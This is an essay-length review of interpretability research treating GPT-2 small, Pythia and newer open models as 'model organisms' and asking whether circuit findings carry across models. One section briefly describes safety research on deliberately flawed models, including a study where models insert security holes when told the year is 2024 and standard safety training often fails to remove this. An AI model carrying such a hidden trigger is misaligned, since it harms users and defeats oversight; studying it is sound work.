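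Pythia's developers also studied when the frequency of a term in the training text begins to affect how well a model answers questions involving it. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, a connection appeared after about 65,000 steps, or 45 per cent of training, but it was largely absent in smaller models. Finding this pattern required searchable training data, many checkpoints and several model sizes, which no earlier public family of models had offered together.

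The Pythia team returned to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7 or 21 per cent of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The altered models showed less gender bias on a test designed to measure it. Each altered model had the same training history as its original up to the change, so comparing the two is like comparing inbred mice that differ by a single mutation.

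The Pythia team trained each model size only once on each version of the data, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance. They considered a multilingual collection but chose English, partly because the Pile was already widely used and they wanted to stay close to common practice. Biologists return to familiar species for much the same reason. Although Pythia was built for studying training, this choice makes it a poor subject for studying how a model learns several languages at once.

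### How concentrated is the research?

The best available count of which models researchers study covers work on syntax, the rules by which words form sentences. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 on how transformers handle syntax. Of more than 3,000 separate results, 30 per cent concerned BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT and its variants accounted for 58 per cent, and the four most studied models, which included GPT-2, for 62 per cent.

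Based on these figures, the effective number of models (the measure applied earlier to species) is at most about eight, no matter how many models the articles covered. Graichen and colleagues attribute BERT's lead to its early availability, good performance and suitability for many questions. They think researchers are now choosing from a wider range of models.

There seems to be no comparable count for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The syntax figures can't substitute for one, because much of that work measured only models' outputs, and because BERT differs from GPT-2 in using the words on both sides of a gap rather than only those before it. The claim that GPT-2 small became a default subject therefore rests on the judgement of people in the field and on the resources built around it. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, describes GPT-2 small as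 extensively studied, but nobody knows whether it accounts for a tenth of the papers or half.

### White mice and fruit flies

Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, compare the role of GPT-2 small in language-learning experiments to that of "guinea pigs or white mice" in biology. They value the model because it is open, small and easy to control. They also argue that a much larger model might memorize an unnatural language, which would hide any preference for natural ones.

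Wang and Ma used "GPT-2 small" to mean the model's design, and they trained new copies on ordinary English and on altered versions, such as one with every sentence reversed. Circuit researchers such as Hanna's team used the name for the particular weights that OpenAI had released. The difference is a little like that between a species and a strain. Two models with the same design can learn different things, so a finding about OpenAI's weights may not hold for a new copy.

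The researchers expect results from GPT-2 small to transfer easily to most large language models, but they did not test any. When they tried an older type of network, the difference between natural and unnatural languages almost disappeared. They also trained only one model per condition, so chance may explain some of their results.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ask what should serve as the field's *Drosophila*, list criteria for a good candidate, and conclude that GPT-2 meets only some of them. They also warn that the choice could steer the field, and they worry about "streetlight interpretability", named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Biologists mostly recognized this risk after their standard species were established, whereas interpretability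 researchers have raised it within a few years of the first circuit studies, while changing subjects is still fairly easy.

### Two meanings of "model organism"

AI safety researchers often use "model organism" in a different sense, to mean a language model they have deliberately trained to have a flaw. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the case for such models in a 2023 essay, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The following year, Hubinger and others trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training removed the behaviour, and it often did not.

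A test model engineered to have a flaw is closer to a mouse strain bred to develop tumours than to a general-purpose laboratory mouse. Researchers make it to study one problem, and it is useful only if its flaw resembles one that might arise by accident. GPT-2 small and Pythia have no deliberate flaw, and researchers use them to study many problems. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results on engineered test models depend strongly on how the models were trained. Two models with the same flaw may therefore not be interchangeable.

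The two kinds can overlap, since a researcher could train a flaw into a Pythia model, just as a geneticist can introduce a mutation into a standard strain. But a survey that only counted uses of the term "model organisms" in AI papers would mix up two different practices.

### Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Interpretability has also moved to larger models. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders worked on models with billions of weights. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 2 models, and has since produced a second version for Gemma 3. Gemma now has the kind of ready-made resources that once gave GPT-2 small an advantage.

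No count establishes which models researchers use most in 2026, but Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen appear repeatedly. *MIB* used Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small to cover a range of sizes, makers, abilities and prominence in the field. In 2025, the paper described Qwen-2.5 as not yet extensively studied. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models.

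Older subjects and tasks still influence this newer work. Venkatesh used indirect-object sentences as the main test because the circuit that handles them in GPT-2 small was already known. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats experiments that another team had done on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, then adds Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can change models more easily than biologists can change species, since downloading a new model takes minutes and TransformerLens supports many of them, but they then have to work without years of accumulated knowledge about the new model's parts.

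### Models built to be easy to study

In 2025 Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to understand. In an ordinary model almost every weight is in use, so each neuron connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they set most of the weights to zero. After each training step they kept only the largest values in each part of the model, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The basic design was still in the style of GPT-2.

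The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks. For each task, the team removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a chosen level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of comparable overall ability.

One task was to close quoted text with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has only 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron is active at either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

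Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the complete model did fail when they tried longer lists. This successful prediction is better evidence that they understood the circuit than its small size is.

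The team worked out only three circuits in detail, and chose them because they looked simple. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable systems. So far the method has been difficult to extend beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without making the models harder to interpret. The models and circuits are free to download, so they could become standard subjects too, but like Bridges's flies, they are easier to study partly because of what their makers removed.

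Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. A bridge is a local key in Sartori's sense, because it gives an explicit rule for carrying a particular result from one model to the other. The results are preliminary, but the bridges let a researcher change something in the sparse model and check whether the ordinary one responds as predicted.

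## Whether findings from GPT-2 small and Pythia hold in other models

Some findings from GPT-2 small and Pythia hold in other models, at least broadly. Models of different sizes develop attention heads that perform the same functions, often at about the same point in training, but the heads are in different parts of the network and sometimes affect the answer differently. Researchers have checked only a few findings in other models, mostly on tasks simple enough for a small model. Newer models also have features that neither GPT-2 small nor Pythia has.

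### Grounds for expecting models to be alike

When biologists extend a result from flies to mice, they can appeal to common ancestry. GPT-2 small and Pythia have no common ancestor, because each began as a set of random weights. But both are transformers trained to predict the next token, and both learned from large amounts of mostly English text. If one solution to a problem is much easier to learn than the alternatives, separate training runs should often arrive at it. The closest parallel in biology is convergent evolution, such as the separate loss of taste genes in whales and seals.

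Induction heads, which are also part of the indirect-object circuit, are a good candidate for a solution that different models share. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and predicts that token again. Text often repeats itself, so this copying helps almost any language model.

Some models do descend from others, since developers usually make a chatbot by training an existing model further, starting from its weights. In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found that several models made this way from Llama 7B still used essentially the original circuit to keep track of which object was in which box. Descent is a firmer basis for generalizing than a shared design, but it does not help extend findings from GPT-2 small or Pythia to the leading open models, which do not descend from either.

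The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that artificial neural networks have a clear representational scope or target, partly because they share no ancestry with living things and partly because researchers do not fully understand how they work. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), however, the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko calls language models such as GPT-2 a "candidate model organism" for the study of language, because they perform tasks that people once thought only humans could do, and scientists can take them apart.

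Both discuss networks as stand-ins for animals or people. The problem is easier when one language model stands in for another, because the two models are made of attention heads and MLPs and learned the same task. But researchers still have to find out which features of one model to expect in another.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the idea that models converge. In the weak version, separately trained models learn the same algorithms but may represent information differently. In the strong version, their representations converge too. They find support for the weak version in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, but less for the strong version, partly because the usual measures of similarity between representations have proved fragile. If only the weak version is true, a description of how GPT-2 small picks out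 a name may apply to another model even though a list of its features may not.

### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

Researchers have to decide what counts as the same circuit before they can ask whether it recurs. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher finds two heads in the fourth layer of Pythia 14M that link adjectives to their nouns. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there would be no reason to expect the same two heads to do this job if the model were trained again from different random weights. An interpretability researcher can therefore find a head by its number only in a copy of the same weights, whereas named cells can be found in any normal worm.

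Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond:

| Correspondence | What the two models would have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | The heads do the same job, so removing them causes similar errors |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
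| Relational | The heads work with the same kinds of other heads |
| Configurational | The heads' weights form similar geometric patterns |

Of the five criteria, Trott considers a functional match the minimum, and probably the only one strictly necessary. Meeting the others makes it more likely that two circuits are alike. Induction heads meet four of the five. They do the same job in models of various sizes, appear at similar times and relative depths, and depend on heads that attend to the previous token. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plainer account of the work, Trott knew of no study that had tested the fifth.

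These distinctions can settle apparent disagreements. Two teams may both be right if one reports that a circuit recurs in another model because they found the same function there, and the other reports that it doesn't because the heads are in different layers.

### Training the same model again

Trott tested the framework on the simplest case available, the same model trained several times from different random starting weights. The test used Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine versions of each size. Trott gave all 36 models ten English stories of about 1,000 words each at 16 points in their training.

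The study looked for heads that attend to the previous token. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that a head gives to token *j* when processing token *i*, its score on a sentence of *n* tokens is

*R* = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1)

with the sum running from the second token to the last. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1. At each point in training, Trott recorded the highest-scoring head in each model.

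Strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their scores. The larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher. The layer containing the strongest heads was much less consistent. It was layer 3 in some versions of Pythia 14M and layer 4 in others, and across sizes the strongest heads tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

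The timing result is convincing for these models, but some of the statistics make it look more precise than it is. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. Each of Pythia's early checkpoints also comes about twice as late in training as the one before, which limits how precisely anyone can date a change. All 36 models were trained on the same data, so the experiment cannot show whether these heads would appear on the same schedule with different text.

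Trott also measured only where the heads attended, without removing them to see what they contributed. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) argues that a head can have the expected attention pattern without being important for the task.

*PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 additional training runs of Pythia models, which brought the total to ten versions at each of five sizes. It reports that performance, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across versions, with some exceptions. However, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which examined how Pythia 14M identifies the intended sense of an ambiguous word, suggests that versions with the same design and data may acquire this ability through different mechanisms.

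Some details of a circuit found in OpenAI's GPT-2 small may likewise be accidents of a single training run.

### From small models to larger ones

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits throughout Pythia's training. They used four previously studied tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. They searched models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

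Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training. This agrees with Trott's later finding about previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on. Name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Above a certain size, larger models did not learn these tasks faster.

Individual attention heads often changed function during training. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as days of the week, lost this ability near the end of training as a different head gained it. The model's performance hardly changed, because other heads compensated.

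Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the known circuit, to find out whether the method of solving the indirect-object task had changed along with the heads. The steps remained important throughout training and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The heads that act directly on the answer accounted for more than 70 per cent of the relevant effect. Unlike the larger models' circuits, Pythia 160M's did not include heads that directly detect a repeated name.

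This is the best evidence that a circuit found in a small model can describe a larger one. But it covers only one family of models, and a larger model might solve a harder task in several ways that a small one could not. The measurements also do not rule out parts that do not fit the known circuit.

Copy suppression heads do the same thing in GPT-2 small and Pythia but have opposite effects on the answer. They lower the score of a word that the model already expects and that has appeared earlier in the text. In GPT-2 small, "Mary" is the leading candidate by the time these heads act, so they lower its score and make the answer worse. In Pythia, both names are strong candidates at that stage, and the heads help by mainly lowering the score of "John", which has appeared twice. Similarly, the same mutation made some strains of mice startle less and others more.

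*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports another difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, which have the same number of layers and heads. It traced the comparison of numbers to two attention heads in GPT-2 small, and to five heads with a contribution from the MLPs in Pythia 160M. Some of this difference may come from the method, because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that GPT-2 small relies heavily on MLPs for the greater-than task.

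Studies that include GPT-2 alongside newer families have also found similarities. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the parts of a model that distinguish living from non-living things. Disabling the 20 highest-ranked parts cut accuracy to 2 per cent in GPT-2, 4 per cent in Qwen 3 4B, 5 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B and 11 per cent in Gemma 3 4B. Disabling other parts for comparison left accuracy at 80 per cent or more. Each model depends on a small set of parts for this task, but the researchers identified each set separately, so the four sets may work differently.

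In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues tried standard circuit methods on Chinchilla, a much larger DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. According to Venkatesh, the methods worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the parts they found did. A technique can therefore transfer to a large model more easily than an explanation.

### A finding that weakened in Llama

In 2024 Francesco Ortu and colleagues studied how language models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete by copying "Google" from the prompt or by recalling "Apple". In both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, a few specialized attention heads seemed to determine which answer the model gave. Pythia 6.9B is about 55 times as large as GPT-2 small and comes from a different organization,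 so the agreement looked like good evidence of a general mechanism.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* repeated the experiments. The original team had meant to include only facts that each model could complete correctly, but GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After correcting the selection, the new team confirmed most of the findings in both models. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 5 to 46 per cent, because these heads suppress the false answer.

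The team then tried Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B. They found one head that strongly favoured copying, while the influence favouring the fact was spread over many heads. Switching off the first head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 per cent.

Llama's heads may be less specialized, or the method may have missed the specialized ones. The team identified important heads by translating the model's internal numbers into word predictions partway through its layers, a technique other researchers have found unreliable in some larger models. In Llama, it showed almost nothing for the first 15 layers, and then a jump in the last layer accounted for about half the final scores. The original procedure therefore does not work in Llama, but a similar mechanism may still exist there.

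The finding also depended on the prompts. More than half of the original GPT-2 small prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and many of the product names included the maker's name, such as "Honda Aviator". With the two heads boosted, the model usually gave the factual answer for such subjects, but it still usually copied for most others. When the team asked a direct question, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer about half the time without any change to its heads. A researcher could have discovered these limits using only GPT-2 small, so it makes sense to vary the prompts before trying another model.

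The indirect-object task may have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3 per cent of their sentences, but *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports 57 per cent and concludes that the model does not solve the task. Both studies compare the same two names, so the sentences or the set-up presumably differed. The second study looked for the circuit in three models with at least a billion active weights instead of in GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 small can handle only some versions of the task, a circuit found on those versions may be a poor guide to a model that handles all of them.

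### When different circuits do the same thing

Researchers usually compare circuits by counting the parts or connections they share. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can be misleading even within one model. They used a simple copying task in which a model sees a series of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the first series again, and must supply the next word. They kept the task the same but drew the words from four bands, ranging from rare to common in Pythia's training text, or from a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of words, which gave 75 circuits.

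The circuits for rare words differed from those for common words and were consistently larger, but connections found with one set of words also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different circuits that did the same thing. Without these tests, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model had a special mechanism for rare words.

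To check that their method could detect a difference, the team also trained small networks on a task with two rules and confirmed that the networks used different parts for each rule. The method detected this difference, but it could still have missed a very small advantage for one kind of word, or a difference at a finer level than connections between whole heads and MLPs.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from each part of a circuit, including those the search had excluded. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points.

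The opposite error can also occur, when a single circuit combines two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit using an equal mixture of indirect-object sentences and sequences to complete. The resulting circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks, where 1 means matching the full model. A circuit found from sequences alone scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task, which is worse than disabling the relevant computation. Someone who saw only the combined circuit and its score would not know that it covered two unrelated abilities.

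Within the indirect-object task, Franco and colleagues (2026) found that different sentence templates produce different families of circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this study did not test whether circuits from one family work on sentences from the other families. Without that test, it is unclear whether the families are separate mechanisms or different samples of the same one.

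These results favour Trott's functional criterion for comparing models. Two circuits with different layouts may do the same job, so low overlap between GPT-2 small and another model is weak evidence that they differ. Good performance on one set of sentences is also weak evidence that two circuits are alike.

### Grouped-query attention

Many newer models also differ from GPT-2 small and Pythia in how their attention heads are built. A head's queries and keys determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and its values determine what information it copies from them. In GPT-2 small and Pythia, each head has its own queries, keys and values. To save memory, these newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

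Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, covered the indirect-object task, induction on random sequences, and recall of facts that all three models in a family knew. In each case Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80 per cent of its performance:

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
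|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | No circuit found | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The Qwen circuits appeared more stable as well as more concentrated. When Venkatesh switched from facts that the whole family knew to all the facts each model knew, the most important heads changed in the two larger Pythia models but not in Qwen. Pythia 6.9B then needed 4 removals instead of 93. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's shape better than model size does, and that large modern models may be easier to interpret than researchers have assumed.

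If this is right, researchers who studied only Pythia could not have discovered it, just as phage researchers who studied only T1 to T7 could not have found lysogeny. Many would also have drawn the wrong conclusion from Pythia, where the induction circuit was spread over more heads in the larger model.

The evidence is not yet strong enough to show whether the findings hold in other models. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, training methods and tokenization, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The factual prompts differed too, since Pythia completed statements and Qwen answered questions. Venkatesh's table lists one removal for factual recall in Qwen2.5 0.5B, but the text lists eight. Venkatesh also found no induction circuit in Pythia 160M, although Tigges and colleagues had identified induction heads operating in that model.

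The counts may not be comparable either. Venkatesh explains the concentration by noting that disabling one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. If each removal in Qwen worked this way, it affected six or seven heads. Six removals in Qwen2.5 1.5B would then have affected up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia 1.4B, and the difference in induction would disappear. For the indirect-object task, the order would reverse, with six heads in Qwen and two in Pythia. Only the gap in factual recall is too large to explain this way.

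It is also not certain what the critical heads do. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer, and removing it might disrupt the processing of almost any text. Venkatesh removed random heads from middle layers for comparison and found no harm, but this does not show that the first-layer heads are specific to the tasks.

Llama 3.1 8B also uses grouped-query attention, but the reproduction study found its heads less specialized than Pythia's. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so neither refutes the other. As Venkatesh says, a proper test would compare models trained identically except for their attention, which is feasible at small sizes.

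### What GPT-2 small and Pythia cannot show

A larger sample of Pythia models would not reveal a phenomenon that all of them lack. Several features that are now common in language models fall into this category, but researchers can study each of them in other open models:

| Missing from GPT-2 small and Pythia | Open models that have it |
|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 |
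| Training to follow instructions | The instruct versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 |
| Long written reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its output; Olmo 3 Think |
| Mixture of experts | OLMoE |

GPT-2 small and Pythia learned only to continue text. Developers train chatbots further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so researchers studying how refusal works need a model that has learned to refuse. Researchers can isolate the effect of the further training by comparing a model before and after it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, examines circuits in both versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

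Many recent models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. GPT-2 small can process at most 1,024 tokens at once and Pythia 2,048, so they could not hold much of such a chain even if they could produce one. Circuit studies of these two models usually explain how a model chooses a single token. Someone studying long reasoning must also explain how a mistake or a plan in one step affects the answer thousands of tokens later, and the two small models are of little use for that.

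In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. OLMoE has 64 experts in a layer and uses eight at a time. Barez and colleagues explain that this complicates standard circuit methods, because changing something in one layer may lead the routers in later layers to choose different experts. It is then hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of the new choices. GPT-2 small and Pythia have no routers, so researchers working on them would not encounter this problem.

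Some newer models are not transformers. Mamba and RWKV update a running summary of the text instead of using standard attention, and some other language models fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have adapted several interpretability methods to Mamba and RWKV with varying success, but findings about attention heads have no direct equivalent in those models.

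Pythia is still useful alongside these newer models. The makers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma publish the final weights but not the full training text, so outsiders cannot look up what text a model had been trained on at a given stage. Trott recommends Pythia and OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, for research on how mechanisms develop. A researcher may therefore need one model to study learning and another to study the behaviour of chatbots, as Beadle needed *Neurospora* for chemistry that was hard to study in the fly.

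The computing time required also limits researchers' ability to study larger models. Barez and colleagues report that training one set of cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours on a graphics processor. Detailed circuit analysis of the largest models remains impractical, so most findings about how language models work still come from models much smaller than the ones people use.

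### Where the parallel with organisms fails

Language models have some large advantages over animals as experimental subjects. A researcher can copy a model exactly, record every number inside it, undo any change, and run it again on a different sentence. The team that reproduced Ortu's experiments could therefore trace a discrepancy to the choice of prompts, without having to rule out hidden differences in conditions like the noise, food or gut microbes that can affect animal experiments.

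Because every copy of GPT-2 small is identical, if a hundred laboratories confirm a circuit in it, they have confirmed it in only one individual. Mouse researchers who all use C57BL/6J face a similar problem, though their animals vary slightly.

A researcher with enough computing power can train Pythia ten times, or change one feature of its design and train it again, to see whether a finding still holds. Biologists cannot rerun evolution to see whether flies would develop the same genes again. Almost no one can retrain the largest models, because training is so expensive and companies do not release the data.

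Researchers can also often study the model they care about directly. Biologists use mice partly because they cannot ethically breed people or disable human genes. Researchers face no such barrier to examining Llama's internals, so they would use a smaller substitute mainly for cost and convenience. One objection to Trott's project is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model, which would leave little need to generalize from one model to another. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how all these circuits resemble one another. The objection is strongest for open models, because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most leading commercial models and would still need to know which findings carry over to them.

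Full access to a model has not guaranteed a correct explanation of it, either. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 Bilal Chughtai and others explained how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team later showed that both were incomplete. These networks were far simpler than GPT-2 small. A finding may fail to hold in a new model because the models differ, or because the original explanation was wrong or incomplete.

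The most serious disadvantage of language models as model organisms is that they go out of date. A fly today works much as Morgan's did, and flies and people have kept their shared genes for hundreds of millions of years, so knowledge about the fly stays useful. But developers change the design and training of language models every year or two. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if models turned out to have little in common, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important ones and hope that these stopped changing every year.

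An outdated model can still be useful for testing methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a collection of tools for finding circuits, checks six search methods on GPT-2 small by comparing the heads they find with those Wang and colleagues identified in 2022. Its developers chose the model because the indirect-object circuit was first worked out there and all six methods fit comfortably in memory at that size. The test barely depends on whether newer models contain the same circuit, as long as the description of the one in GPT-2 small is accurate.
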